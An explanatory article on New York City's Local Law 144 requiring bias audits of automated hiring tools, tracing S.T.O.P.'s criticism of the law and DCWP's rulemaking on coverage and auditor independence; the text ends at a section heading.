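# The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's criticism of New York City's law on automated hiring audits

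## What does Local Law 144 require, and who is S.T.O.P.?

Local Law 144 of 2021, a New York City law, forbids employers to use software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the test and notify candidates before using the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rules and began to enforce the law on July 5, 2023. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy and civil rights group, had opposed the bill since 2020. A week before enforcement began, it dismissed the audits as "civil rights theater".

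The lawyer Albert Fox Cahn founded S.T.O.P. in 2019, and most of its work concerns the police. Its advocacy manager told EFF, a digital rights organisation, that one of its first successes was a city law ordering the police department to disclose the surveillance technology it uses. In 2020 the group sued the department and forced it to stop making people remove religious head coverings for mugshots. Hiring software is a minor part of its agenda, but it fits the group's interest in whom surveillance harms. S.T.O.P. (2023) describes its work as highlighting discriminatory effects on Muslim Americans, immigrants and communities of color. Cahn had earlier been legal director of CAIR-NY, a Muslim civil rights organisation, according to Just Security's *Albert Fox Cahn*, and as executive director of S.T.O.P. he was its main voice on Local Law 144. Michelle Dahl took over as executive director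 in October 2025 and told supporters in *Introducing our new Executive Director!* (2025) that Cahn would stay on as a board member and founder-in-residence.

### What an employer has to do

The duties apply to an "automated employment decision tool", or AEDT. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines this as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. A process qualifies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary judgment in hiring or promotion. Spreadsheets and junk email filters do not count.

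DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (April 2023) defines when a tool's assistance counts as substantial. The employer must be relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other single criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight, and lets neither overrule the other, therefore has no AEDT and no obligations under the law.

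An employer that uses a covered tool needs a bias audit no more than a year old. The law describes this audit only as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that includes, at a minimum, a test for disparate impact, a difference in outcomes between groups regardless of intent. The final rule disqualifies an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material financial interest in either. But DCWP does not approve auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product, according to the agency's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

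The auditor normally uses historical data, which are records of how the tool has assessed real candidates. Several employers that use the same tool can pool their records and share one audit, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead but must explain why. DCWP has not set a threshold for statistical significance or requirements for test data, but it forbids auditors to fill gaps in the data by using software to infer candidates' race or sex.

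Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, in the employment section of its website. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios the auditor calculated. It must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an AEDT, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A standing notice on a careers page is enough. Ten business days after posting it, the employer can start using the tool on applicants for any job, regardless of when the job was advertised. Under the law, the notice should also allow candidates to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. The final rule requires the employer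 to explain how to make such a request, but does not require it to offer an alternative process. Candidates can also ask in writing what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. The employer has 30 days to answer unless its website already gives this information.

The law sets civil fines of up to $500 for a first violation and for each further violation on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later violation. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit or a posted summary is a separate violation, as is each failure to give a required notice. If the city charged for every day, thirty days of using an unaudited tool would cost between $14,500 and $44,000, before any fines over notice. In 2022 DCWP proposed fines near the upper end of these ranges, with $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each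 one after that.

The city enforces the law. DCWP takes complaints, and the city's lawyers can go to court to compel compliance. The law doesn't expressly let a rejected candidate sue over a missing audit, but it preserves any right to sue that the candidate already has. DCWP refers complaints of actual discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### Who is covered, and which groups the audit leaves out

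Local Law 144 makes employers and employment agencies responsible for having the automated hiring tools they use audited. A tool's developer has no such duty, even if a hundred employers use the tool.

Whether a tool needs an audit depends on where the job is, and only city residents are entitled to notice. DCWP told audit firms in May 2023 that a position in the city requires an audit and a position outside it does not. For a fully remote position, the answer depends on where the employer has offices. A New Jersey commuter who applies for an office job in Manhattan therefore has no right to be told about the tool, even though it must be audited. A Brooklyn resident who applies for an office job in Newark normally gets neither protection.

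The law covers screening at any stage, including a first pass through résumés to decide who gets an interview. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific position. If an employer uses software to search a résumé bank or to choose whom to invite to apply, the law does not cover the people the software passes over.

The law takes its protected groups from the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The categories are sex and race or ethnicity, and the final rule adds combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women or Asian men. Age, disability, religion and sexual orientation are not included. An employer could post excellent figures for a tool that rejects nearly every applicant over fifty, and the audit would still meet the city's requirements. The tool might well break other laws, but the published summary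 would not reveal the problem.

An auditor may also leave a group out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's numbers and the reason for the exclusion.

### The impact ratio

The central figure in every audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward, and then divides it by the rate of the group with the highest rate:

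impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool puts forward 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The men's rate is 25% and the women's is 15%. Men have the higher rate, so their ratio is 1.00. The women's ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.60, which means a woman was 60% as likely as a man to be put forward.

Many tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. In one of DCWP's own examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men but 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82 for women. But Hispanic men have a scoring rate of 75% and Asian women one of 25%, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. None of the ratios for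 sex or race alone is nearly that low, which is why the auditor also calculates ratios for the combined categories.

That sample included only twelve Asian women, and with numbers this small, one or two people can change a ratio substantially. DCWP's other example has 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selects seven, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90.

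### Is there a pass mark?

Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to read such ratios. They generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which employers and agencies have used for nearly fifty years, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). In the worked example, the ratio for women is 0.60, and the tool would have had to select 80 of them to reach 0.80. The rule was never conclusive on its own. An employer could still defend a selection procedure by showing that it was job-related and necessary to the business, and a smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant.

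DCWP described its calculations as consistent with the section of the guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule, but neither Local Law 144 nor the final rule adopts that threshold or sets any other ratio at which a tool fails. DCWP included the 0.33 for Asian women in its rule to illustrate how to fill in the table, and did not comment on whether an employer should keep using the tool.

The law also doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. In its FAQ, DCWP responded to the question of whether employers must stop using a tool when an audit seems to show disparate impact by stating that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer whose tool selects women at 60% of the rate for men complies with Local Law 144 as long as it has the audit, posts the figures and gives notice. Using a tool without an audit breaks the law even if the tool selects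 every group at the same rate.

DCWP reminded employers in the same answer that other laws still apply. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that New York State's amended Human Rights Law covers disparate impact, so an employer that publishes a poor ratio and keeps using the tool may be giving evidence to a future plaintiff. That puts real pressure on employers, but it depends on somebody reading the summary and suing under a different statute.

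The federal rules that the city's law draws on may soon change. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the Justice Department, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines' interpretive portions, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The city's formula would still apply, because DCWP wrote it out in full in its own rule. The audit categories are less secure, because the city defines them as the groups that employers must report on the federal EEO-1 form, and in July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish that report. If the proposal goes through, the Council or DCWP may have to write the groups into city law directly.

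### From bill to enforcement

Council members introduced the bill in 2020 as Int. 1894-2020. It originally covered the sale of hiring tools, whereas the final law regulates their use. S.T.O.P. and eleven other organisations objected to the early version that November in *Re Int 1894-2020 Sale of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2020). The Council passed an amended bill a year later, by 38 votes to 4 according to CDIA. A "message of necessity" from the mayor allowed the Council to vote without the usual waiting period.

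Mayor Bill de Blasio then neither signed nor vetoed the bill. Under state law, as published by the New York State Senate, a local law is adopted if the mayor doesn't act on it within 30 days. Bloomberg Government's *NYC Targets Artificial Intelligence Bias in Hiring Under New Law* (2021) reported that de Blasio had said he supported the measure, so his inaction was not a protest. S.T.O.P. had wanted a veto. Its 2023 press statement names Eric Adams as the mayor it had appealed to, but Adams took office in January 2022, about three weeks after the bill became law.

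| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Council members introduce Int. 1894-2020 |
| November 10, 2021 | The Council passes the amended bill |
| December 2021 | The bill becomes law without the mayor's signature |
| September 23, 2022 | DCWP publishes a first draft of its rule |
| December 23, 2022 | DCWP publishes a second draft, with a revised definition of the tools |
| January 1, 2023 | The law takes effect |
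| April 6, 2023 | DCWP adopts the final rule |
| July 5, 2023 | DCWP begins enforcement |

The law took effect three months before employers had a final rule to follow. DCWP postponed enforcement first to April 15, 2023, as Hogan Lovells' *United States of America* notes, and then to July.

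## Why did S.T.O.P. oppose the bill, and what did it want instead?

S.T.O.P. wanted New York to regulate hiring software. It opposed Int. 1894-2020 because the bill allowed a vendor to audit its product, find bias and keep selling it.

Cahn (2020), in *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, made this argument to the City Council's Committee on Technology on November 13, 2020. He praised the bill's aim and offered to help redraft it. He said the city had strong laws against employment discrimination but had yet to apply them meaningfully to many automated systems. He added that one biased system could harm thousands or millions of applicants, far more than any single employer could. According to CBS News' *New York City wants to restrict artificial intelligence in hiring*, he told the Council that the bill as worded would be "a rubber stamp for some of the worst forms of algorithmic discrimination".

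### The testimony of November 2020

Cahn argued that the bill covered only a small part of the software that vendors were already marketing to employers. He wanted it to apply to anything that aims to "automate, aid, or replace" human decisions about employment, including promotions, schedules and raises. The word "aid" would have made the law much broader than the final version's "substantially assist or replace" test. For example, software that ranks résumés for a recruiter who then reads all of them aids a decision, but it may not meet that test.

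He also objected that the bill required an audit without defining one. There was no meaningful guidance on how to audit many kinds of software, so he asked the Council to write an enforceable standard and to require an independent firm to do the work. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (Stoyanovich, 2020) strongly supported the bill but raised the same concern. Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, asked for uniform public criteria and for audits that also test whether a tool can identify good candidates, since a useless tool that picks people at random would still treat every group alike.

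Even a rigorous audit would not have stopped anyone from using a biased tool, because the bill did not outlaw such tools. Cahn wanted firms to report every audit result, good or bad, to the city's Commission on Human Rights. He also wanted the law to ban any tool with reported evidence of bias in the previous year, and to penalise both the vendors that sold biased tools and the employers that used them. Such a ban needs a definition of bias, which Cahn left to the redrafting. The definition would have been hard to write because, as a letter attached to his testimony acknowledged, courts have refused to adopt a single arithmetic measure of discrimination, since the right measure depends on the context.

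Cahn asked for vendors and employers to be jointly and severally liable, so that a worker could recover full damages from either company, even if the other had no money. AI Now (2020), a research institute that testified at the same hearing, said that several prominent vendors offered to cover customers' legal fees or liabilities. An employer with such a promise has less reason to check what it is buying, and the promise gives a rejected applicant no claim against the vendor. Cahn also wanted the city to be liable, so that its 325,000 workers could bring the same claims as private employees.

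Finally, Cahn wanted a private right of action, which would let affected people sue under the law without waiting for an agency. He called private suits a "force multiplier" for public enforcement, but only if employers or vendors that lost had to pay the winning side's attorneys' fees. Otherwise, the people most at risk from biased software would be the least likely to get to court. Schwarz (2020) made the same request on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, arguing that the Commission on Human Rights had too little capacity to enforce the law.

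### The coalition letter and the problem with pre-sale audits

The attached letter, dated November 11, 2020, came from twelve groups, including S.T.O.P., the NYCLU, the Legal Aid Society and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. They repeated most of Cahn's requests and also asked that audits consider less discriminatory alternatives to a tool and test whether disabled people could use it. They wanted workers to have the opportunity to audit a hiring process themselves. They also wanted the Commission to publish results as far as possible and keep a "banned list" of biased tools.

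The groups' most technical objection was that the audit required by the original bill, which took place before a vendor sold a tool, could not by itself establish compliance with the city's Human Rights Law. That law measures disparate impact against the relevant applicants or available workforce for a particular job, and a vendor doesn't have that information before the sale. An employer's defence that a practice serves a business objective also depends on the job.

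Suppose, for example, that a vendor tests its tool on 100 men and 100 women applying to a hospital, and on another 100 men and 100 women applying to a software company. The tool selects 50 men and 60 women for the hospital, but 40 men and 20 women for the software company. Across both employers, the tool selects 45% of men and 40% of women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.89. At the software company alone, it is 0.50. A software company that relied on the combined figure would not know that the tool selected women at half the rate of men for its own jobs.

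Liz O'Sullivan, whose firm Parity audited such tools, described the same problem in comments to DCWP in 2022. She wrote that a tool might be fair for nursing jobs but discriminate heavily in engineering, and that good results in one could hide bad results in the other. Moving the audit requirement from sale to use only partly solved this, because employers can still share one audit.

The twelve groups said they could not support the bill as drafted. In S.T.O.P.'s announcement of the letter, *12 Civil Rights Groups Warn NYC Legislation May 'Rubberstamp' Biased A.I* (2020), Cahn said loopholes would let employers escape liability even when they used biased tools. A spokesperson for Laurie Cumbo, the bill's sponsor, told CBS News that the bill was likely to change in response to feedback.

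### What the Council accepted

The text that the New York City Council passed a year later met some of these requests:

| Request in 2020 | Law as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use an independent auditor | Requires one | Adopted |
| Involve employers in audits, not only vendors | Makes employers responsible for having the tools they use audited | Adopted |
| Preserve claims under other laws | Preserves existing rights to sue and the Commission's powers | Adopted |
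| Cover any software that aids an employment decision | Covers many technologies, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" judgment | Partly adopted |
| Cover promotions, schedules and raises as well as hiring | Covers hiring and promotion | Partly adopted |
| Define an enforceable audit standard | Requires a test for disparate impact, but sets no method or pass mark | Partly adopted |
| Report results to the Commission on Human Rights | Requires a summary on the employer's website | Partly adopted |
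| Test accessibility and consider less discriminatory alternatives | No requirement | Refused |
| Ban tools with evidence of bias | No ban | Refused |
| Make vendors and employers jointly liable | Places duties only on employers and employment agencies | Refused |
| Let victims sue under the law and recover attorneys' fees | Creates no new right to sue | Refused |
| Cover hiring by city agencies expressly | Does not mention city agencies | Not addressed |

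The Council agreed to S.T.O.P.'s requests about who should conduct the audit and whose use of a hiring tool should require one, but it refused the requests that would have imposed consequences for a bad result.

S.T.O.P. (2021) acknowledged that the Council had adopted some of the advocates' improvements, but said the final version fell far short of their demands. In an opinion piece for Gotham Gazette, Cahn and Evan Enzer, a legal fellow at S.T.O.P., wrote that the amendments had made the bill "even weaker". That claim is hard to reconcile with the group's acknowledgment. Without the amendments, an employer could have kept using, without an audit, a tool it had built or already bought.

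The charge fits the last round of changes better. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, complained that lawmakers had weakened a once-promising bill in private at the last minute. Its president, Alexandra Givens, said in Insurance Journal's *New York City Aims to Be First to Rein in AI Hiring Tools* (2021) that the final text effectively held employers only to existing civil rights requirements on race, ethnicity and gender. The final text also left out disability, even though twenty organisations had asked the Council, in the Center's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), to protect disabled applicants.

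### From a better audit to a moratorium

While the bill was pending, S.T.O.P. stopped asking for a better audit and asked the Council to drop the audit requirement. In S.T.O.P.'s 2021 *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, thirteen organisations called for a complete moratorium on automated employment decision tools "until a viable regulatory structure can be developed". They argued that experts did not agree on what an effective bias audit would look like, and that no audit could prevent every harm. They also argued that the fines were so low that developers would treat them as a cost of doing business, and that without private lawsuits even that deterrent was doubtful.

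Only four of the twelve groups behind the 2020 letter signed this one: S.T.O.P., AI Now, BetaNYC and the National Employment Law Project. The others did not necessarily disagree with it. The NYCLU did not sign, for example, although Schwarz had called in his 2020 testimony for outright bans or moratoria on technologies with a significant discriminatory impact.

Cahn and Justin Sherman, S.T.O.P.'s technology adviser, made the fullest case for a moratorium in Fast Company's *We don't need weak laws governing AI in hiring*. They argued that a weak law could be worse than none because it would give people a false sense that companies were accountable. They also said that nobody knew whether bias audits worked, and that much hiring software was too complex and opaque to audit meaningfully. Pymetrics, a vendor that backed the bill, said it could remove bias from its models, but Cahn and Sherman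 argued that the model was only one part of the system. They compared trusting the whole system on that basis to declaring a car safe because its engine runs well, when its brakes might be faulty.

S.T.O.P. also suspected that vendors and auditing firms could make millions from a law that left the details of audits largely to them, and that companies that shaped the rules to suit themselves in New York could do the same elsewhere. Pymetrics lobbied for the bill, and Insurance Journal reported that the legislation favoured firms like Pymetrics that already published fairness audits. This commercial interest was a good reason to want someone other than the industry to set the standard, though it did not in itself make the law a bad one.

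In calling for a moratorium, S.T.O.P. changed its position on audits more than it acknowledged. In 2020 Cahn had asked for a ban on tools with reported evidence of bias, which assumes that audits can identify the biased ones. By 2021 he was arguing that nobody knew whether they could. If audits are that unreliable, a banned list will miss biased tools and may include fair ones, so suspending all the tools is consistent with his later argument. But neither the letter nor the opinion piece gave a deadline for the moratorium or a test for ending it. In the meantime, employers would use what Cahn and Sherman called "manual HR techniques". The two admitted that this was imperfect and might hold back some helpful technology.

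### The veto request and its three predictions

On November 11, 2021, the day after the Council passed the amended bill, S.T.O.P. asked Mayor de Blasio to veto it. In a statement, Cahn predicted that the city would be unable to enforce the law, that it would protect civil rights "in name only", and that it would encourage more companies to use biased and invasive tools.

Cahn based the prediction about enforcement on what city agencies had told lawmakers about their capacity. The Gotham Gazette piece cited the Commission on Human Rights and mistakenly said that the law left enforcement to it. Enforcement falls to DCWP and the city's lawyers, so the Commission's lack of staff was weak evidence about how well the law would be enforced, although another agency might also have been short of staff.

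Cahn and Enzer also wrote that "almost nothing" would happen to a company that ignored the audit requirement. The daily fines could add up to more than half a million dollars in a year. That may be a small sum for a bank, but it is still substantial, so the claim holds only if the city rarely finds or fines offenders.

The words "in name only" referred to what the law leaves out. Cahn and Enzer objected that it set no consequences for a poor result and that a published summary would not tell outsiders enough to analyse the tool themselves. They wanted to know how the developer had trained it and how employers used it. The prediction would be wrong if employers dropped or repaired tools after bad audits, or if applicants used the published figures to bring successful claims under other laws.

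The third prediction, that the law would do harm, was the boldest. Cahn and Enzer expected vendors to tell customers that they could safely automate as long as they met the city's weak rules. Givens similarly worried that audits would become a "fig leaf" for risky products. But a law with audits, notices and fines can also discourage employers from automating. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *Hearing Report* that Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management told a state hearing that unclear terms in Local Law 144 had led employers either to do more than the law required or to delay adopting automated tools. Alonso's account is not neutral, because he represented an industry group that was criticising a new bill, but it describes one way the law could have slowed automation rather than encouraged it.

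In *Gotham Gazette*, Cahn and Enzer asked for a new bill with deep transparency, a ban on biased systems and a private right of action. Cahn had wanted something similar a year earlier. When S.T.O.P. requested a veto, it did not repeat the call for a general moratorium.

### Would a moratorium have been better?

A moratorium on hiring software would have left people to review applications, and people are biased too. Athena Karp, chief executive of the hiring platform HiredScore, told the Council that human reviewers cannot "un-see" details such as a shared college or hometown. *Testimony of Pauline Kim*, given to the EEOC, says that automated tools could remove some forms of human bias. Cahn and Enzer accepted that racism "runs rampant in human hiring" but argued that AI was worse.

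Their main example, a recruiting tool that Amazon built in 2014, is inconclusive. The tool marked down graduates of women's colleges because it had learned from the résumés of earlier applicants, most of them men. Amazon scrapped it, and CBS News reported that the company had never used it. The case shows that software can copy human discrimination, but also that a company can find the fault by examining the software. An auditor can rerun a program on the same résumés with one detail changed, which is much harder to do with a recruiter who has already made a decision.

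This advantage depends on someone having access to the software. Schwarz cited a faulty Medicaid program in Arkansas whose errors came to light only after long litigation forced disclosure of its code. Cahn's point about scale also holds, because one vendor's mistake can affect applicants at hundreds of companies. Stoyanovich thought it was dangerous to take on faith the vendors' claim that human bias makes algorithms the only viable option. Local Law 144 does not help settle this dispute, because employers must publish impact ratios for their software but not for the people it assists or replaces.

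A moratorium would also have burdened large employers. NYU Langone Health told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, about a thousand a day, and needed data analytics to process them. The hospital group was objecting to the law's notice period and had an interest in emphasizing its workload, but Cahn and Sherman did not explain how an employer of that size would process its applications by hand.

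Supporters of the bill also replied that the city could begin with disclosure and strengthen the law later. They compared it to New York's rule that chain restaurants must post calorie counts, which became a national model. Stoyanovich told Built In NYC that the bill was a meaningful step, and in Fortune's *A.I. hiring software faces a regulatory reckoning* she called it a "big deal" as the first attempt by any US government to regulate automated hiring systems. Her strongest argument was that most applicants did not know when employers were using software to evaluate them. People can't challenge a tool they have never heard of, and legislators can't easily write good rules for it.

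Cahn and Stoyanovich agreed on much of what was wrong with the bill, and both warned of a "rubber stamp", but they disagreed about what a weak first law would lead to. Stoyanovich hoped it would produce the information and public pressure needed for a stronger one, whereas Cahn feared that companies would cite it as proof that the problem was solved. Her argument is better as long as employers disclose the tools they use and lawmakers return to the subject. If employers can avoid disclosure, the city gets neither that information nor the protection of a moratorium.

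### What S.T.O.P. has sought since

In May 2024 S.T.O.P. launched a campaign for four bills in the state legislature, after what its staff attorney Nina Loshkajian called years of "toothless regulations" (S.T.O.P., 2024). The Bossware and Oppressive Technologies Act, which would restrict electronic monitoring of employees, was closest to its earlier work on employment. The others would create a chief AI officer for the state, ban police use of biometric surveillance and regulate automated decisions by public bodies. The legislature passed the last of these, the LOADinG Act, in 2024, according to EPIC's *New York AI Act Memo of Support* (2025).

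S.T.O.P. later sought a narrower moratorium. In *Testimony by Dario Maestro*, Maestro (2024) asked the City Council on the group's behalf to temporarily suspend the city's own use of AI in sensitive areas, and to specify standards for AI tools and audits in a bill governing that use.

In January 2026 the group testified on the New York AI Act, a state bill that covers employment, housing and health care. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that supports the bill, says it would require companies to tell people before using AI to make decisions about them, let them opt out or appeal, and require regular independent audits. The bill also includes the private right of action that the City Council had refused. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*, the Senate passed the bill in June 2025, but it died in the Assembly and was back before the Senate Finance Committee in May 2026.

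Corinne Worthington, who testified for S.T.O.P., supported the private right of action and again asked for developers and the companies using their tools to be jointly liable. She argued that an employer should not escape liability by relying on a developer's inadequate audit. Gonzalez also records that Worthington objected to the bill's reliance on a risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, because NIST had not designed it for audits and it offered no way to decide who counts as an independent auditor or whether an algorithm passes or fails. She wanted the state attorney general or a special commission to write a New York standard instead.

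Danny Manimbo of the audit firm Schellman disputed her claim that no adequate standard existed. He pointed to ISO 42001, an international standard that accredited bodies already use to certify companies. But that certificate shows how well a company governs its AI, and a company that governs it well can still use a tool that rejects too many women. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, an industry group, agreed with Worthington that auditing standards were missing, but used this to argue against the audit requirement. He said companies would feel pressure to choose auditors that gave them favourable results.

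## Did the city's final rules weaken the audits?

On June 29, 2023, six days before DCWP began enforcing Local Law 144, S.T.O.P. warned that the law would be a "civil rights disaster". Cahn said New York was "rubber stamping AI when it should be fighting it", and that companies and auditing firms could claim their technology passed "whatever audits they invent".

By then DCWP had published two drafts and a final rule. The final rule gives auditors less freedom to devise their own methods than Cahn implied. Every auditor must calculate the required impact ratios and report how many people the calculations omit because their sex or race is unknown. Auditors may add other fairness tests but may not substitute them for the ratios, which the employer must publish however bad they are.

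Cahn had a stronger case on the word "passes", because without a pass mark the city has no standard for saying that a tool failed. The auditor also doesn't have to examine how the tool works. In *New Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021*, Schwarz (2023) told DCWP that the NYCLU thought a proper audit would examine where the training data came from, whether the tool used proxies for race or sex, whether less discriminatory inputs were available, and whether the job really required the traits that the tool measured. He pointed out that the law makes a disparate impact test only one part of an audit. DCWP required none of the additional checks.

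At a hearing that DCWP (2023) held on January 23, 2023, Stoyanovich described a fault that impact ratios can miss. Her team had tested Crystal, a tool that infers personality from a résumé, and found that it often produced different profiles from the PDF and plain-text versions of the same résumé.

### S.T.O.P.'s part in the rulemaking

Cahn's statement attacked the law and did not mention DCWP's rules. S.T.O.P. posted no online comment on either draft of the rules and was not among the ten witnesses at the January hearing. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* includes the 19 comments on the second draft. S.T.O.P. may have emailed its views to the agency or spoken at an earlier hearing on November 4, 2022. Seyfarth (2022), a law firm whose partners testified at that hearing, reported that more than 275 people attended.

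In a June 2023 statement, S.T.O.P. listed its earlier work on the law. The letters and opinion pieces it cited were all from 2020 and 2021, and the only item from 2023 was an episode of John Oliver's television show that had cited Cahn on AI. The statement also said that the group's coalition had "repeatedly called for an outright ban on A.I. in employment", although the twelve groups' 2020 letter had asked for a ban only on biased tools.

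Other organisations made the detailed case against the rules, and many of them, unlike S.T.O.P., had welcomed the law and wanted it to work. DCWP accepted some of their suggestions and rejected others:

| Subject | First draft, September 2022 | Second draft, December 2022 | Final rule, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use that requires an audit | The output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules or modifies other conclusions | Drops "or modifies" | As in December |
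| Technology | Must meet three technical conditions | Same three conditions | Drops the third condition |
| Auditor | Anyone not involved in using or developing the tool | Also bars employees of the employer or vendor and people with a financial interest in either | As in December |
| Data | No general requirement | Historical data, which employers may pool; test data if there is too little | As in December, with examples |
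| Tools that give scores | Compare average scores | Compare the share of each group above the median | As in December, with the number of applicants |
| Very small groups | Include in the ratios | Include in the ratios | May exclude groups below 2% of the data |

### Which tools need an audit?

The Council left "substantially assist" undefined, and DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) supplied the three alternative tests in the first row of the table. In a second notice with the same title, DCWP deleted the words "or modify".

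Suppose a recruiter rates a candidate 8 out of 10, sees a poor software score and lowers the rating to 6. The score has modified the recruiter's conclusion without overruling it. The first draft would have required an audit in this case, but the final rule requires one only if the employer gives the score more weight than any other factor.

Schwarz showed that the test based on weight could produce odd results. An employer could give two automated tools equal weight and not have to audit either, even if no person contributed to the decision. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, in a letter in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), asked about a score that counts for 20% alongside eight other factors at 10% each. DCWP's wording requires an audit of that score but not of Schwarz's two tools, which count for 50% each.

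Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, wrote that very few organisations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a decision. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, expected employers to say that every decision was holistic and that no factor outweighed the rest. It warned that regulators would find it hard to uncover a false description and harder still to prove a violation. The firm asked DCWP to drop the comparison of weights and restore the words "or modify".

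BABL AI, an audit firm, said that in its experience employers very rarely used software in any of the three ways. It gave the example of an interview tool that displays a candidate's computed personality scores on the same screen as other information, or a click away. The vendor can say that the scores are one factor among many and that the recruiter decides. BABL AI had a commercial interest in a broader law, because more covered tools would mean more audits, but groups without such an interest reached the same conclusion. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned in *Revised Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023) that employers could avoid the law by calling a tool's outputs "recommendations", even if the people who received them approved them automatically.

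Some critics overstated the problem, because a tool can need an audit even if a person reviews every result, as long as its score carries the most weight. Andrew Hamilton, a former president of the New York chapter of the National Black MBA Association, told the DCWP hearing that the draft required audits only where an employer had handed hiring over to computers completely. Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law, described the test similarly and called it a possible loophole. In the final rule, DCWP added that an employer needs an audit even if it uses the tool only to screen candidates early in the process. That partly addressed a concern from TruEra, a company that tests AI models, about tools that narrow many résumés to a short list for people to review.

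Business groups thought the first draft's three tests were reasonable or too broad. The payroll company ADP welcomed them because they confined the law to tools that were the primary factor in a decision. In *Proposed Rules, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to keep only the first test, which would have exempted any employer that considered anything besides the software's output. It also asked for an exemption for automated searches of résumés for skills or experience. The Chamber argued that broad rules would reduce the number of candidates employers could consider during a labour shortage, and that AI helped employers avoid unconscious bias.

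DCWP said only that it had changed the definition "to ensure it is focused". That aim is defensible, since an employer facing daily fines should be able to tell whether the law applies to it. The Center for Democracy & Technology's alternative, which would have covered any output that was "an important or significant factor", would have caused many disputes too. But DCWP's test is clear only if employers know how much weight they give each factor, and outsiders can't check those weights.

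DCWP did, however, widen the range of software the law covers. Both drafts exempted software unless its developer had refined it through cross-validation or with training and testing data. Cross-validation means repeatedly training a model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. Nathan Mondragon of HireVue, which sells video interview software, told the hearing that this refinement was an optional step in building a machine learning model, so vendors that skipped it would avoid the law. The final rule drops that condition but still requires a computer to have identified at least some of the inputs and their importance. Data & Society had also objected to this remaining condition, because people usually choose which inputs a résumé tool uses and a simple tool can be as biased as a complicated one.

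### Who may carry out the audit?

The first draft of the rules would have come close to letting companies audit themselves. It barred only people involved in using or developing a tool from auditing it, and in its examples a vendor audited its own product and an employer audited the tool it was using. In an October 2022 comment to DCWP, Mike Fetzer pointed out that the auditor did not have to belong to a separate company. A vendor could have assigned the audit to employees in another department.

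The second draft ended that by adding the bans on employment and financial ties. In its new examples, both companies give their data to an independent auditor. DCWP kept this version in the final rule, although ADP and the Chamber asked it to return to the earlier one. ADP argued that a company's own experts often understood its systems best and that the market for outside auditors was still new. The Chamber said that outside auditors would cost more and that, without universal standards or certification, nobody could guarantee their methods were valid.

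The Chamber's second point resembles Cahn's 2021 argument that nobody knew whether bias audits worked. Cahn concluded that the city should suspend the tools, while the Chamber concluded that companies should be free to use internal auditors. But an employee of the vendor has no better standard to work from than an outside auditor, and has more reason to be lenient.

The stricter definition still leaves a conflict of interest, because an auditing firm may want repeat business from the company whose tool it examines. One online commenter warned DCWP that unregulated auditors might favour large clients. ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria for AI, wanted the city to adopt the independence standards that apply to financial auditors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed a smaller change, which was to require that auditors exercise impartial judgment,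 not just that they be "capable of exercising" it, but DCWP adopted neither proposal.

### Whose data may the auditor use?

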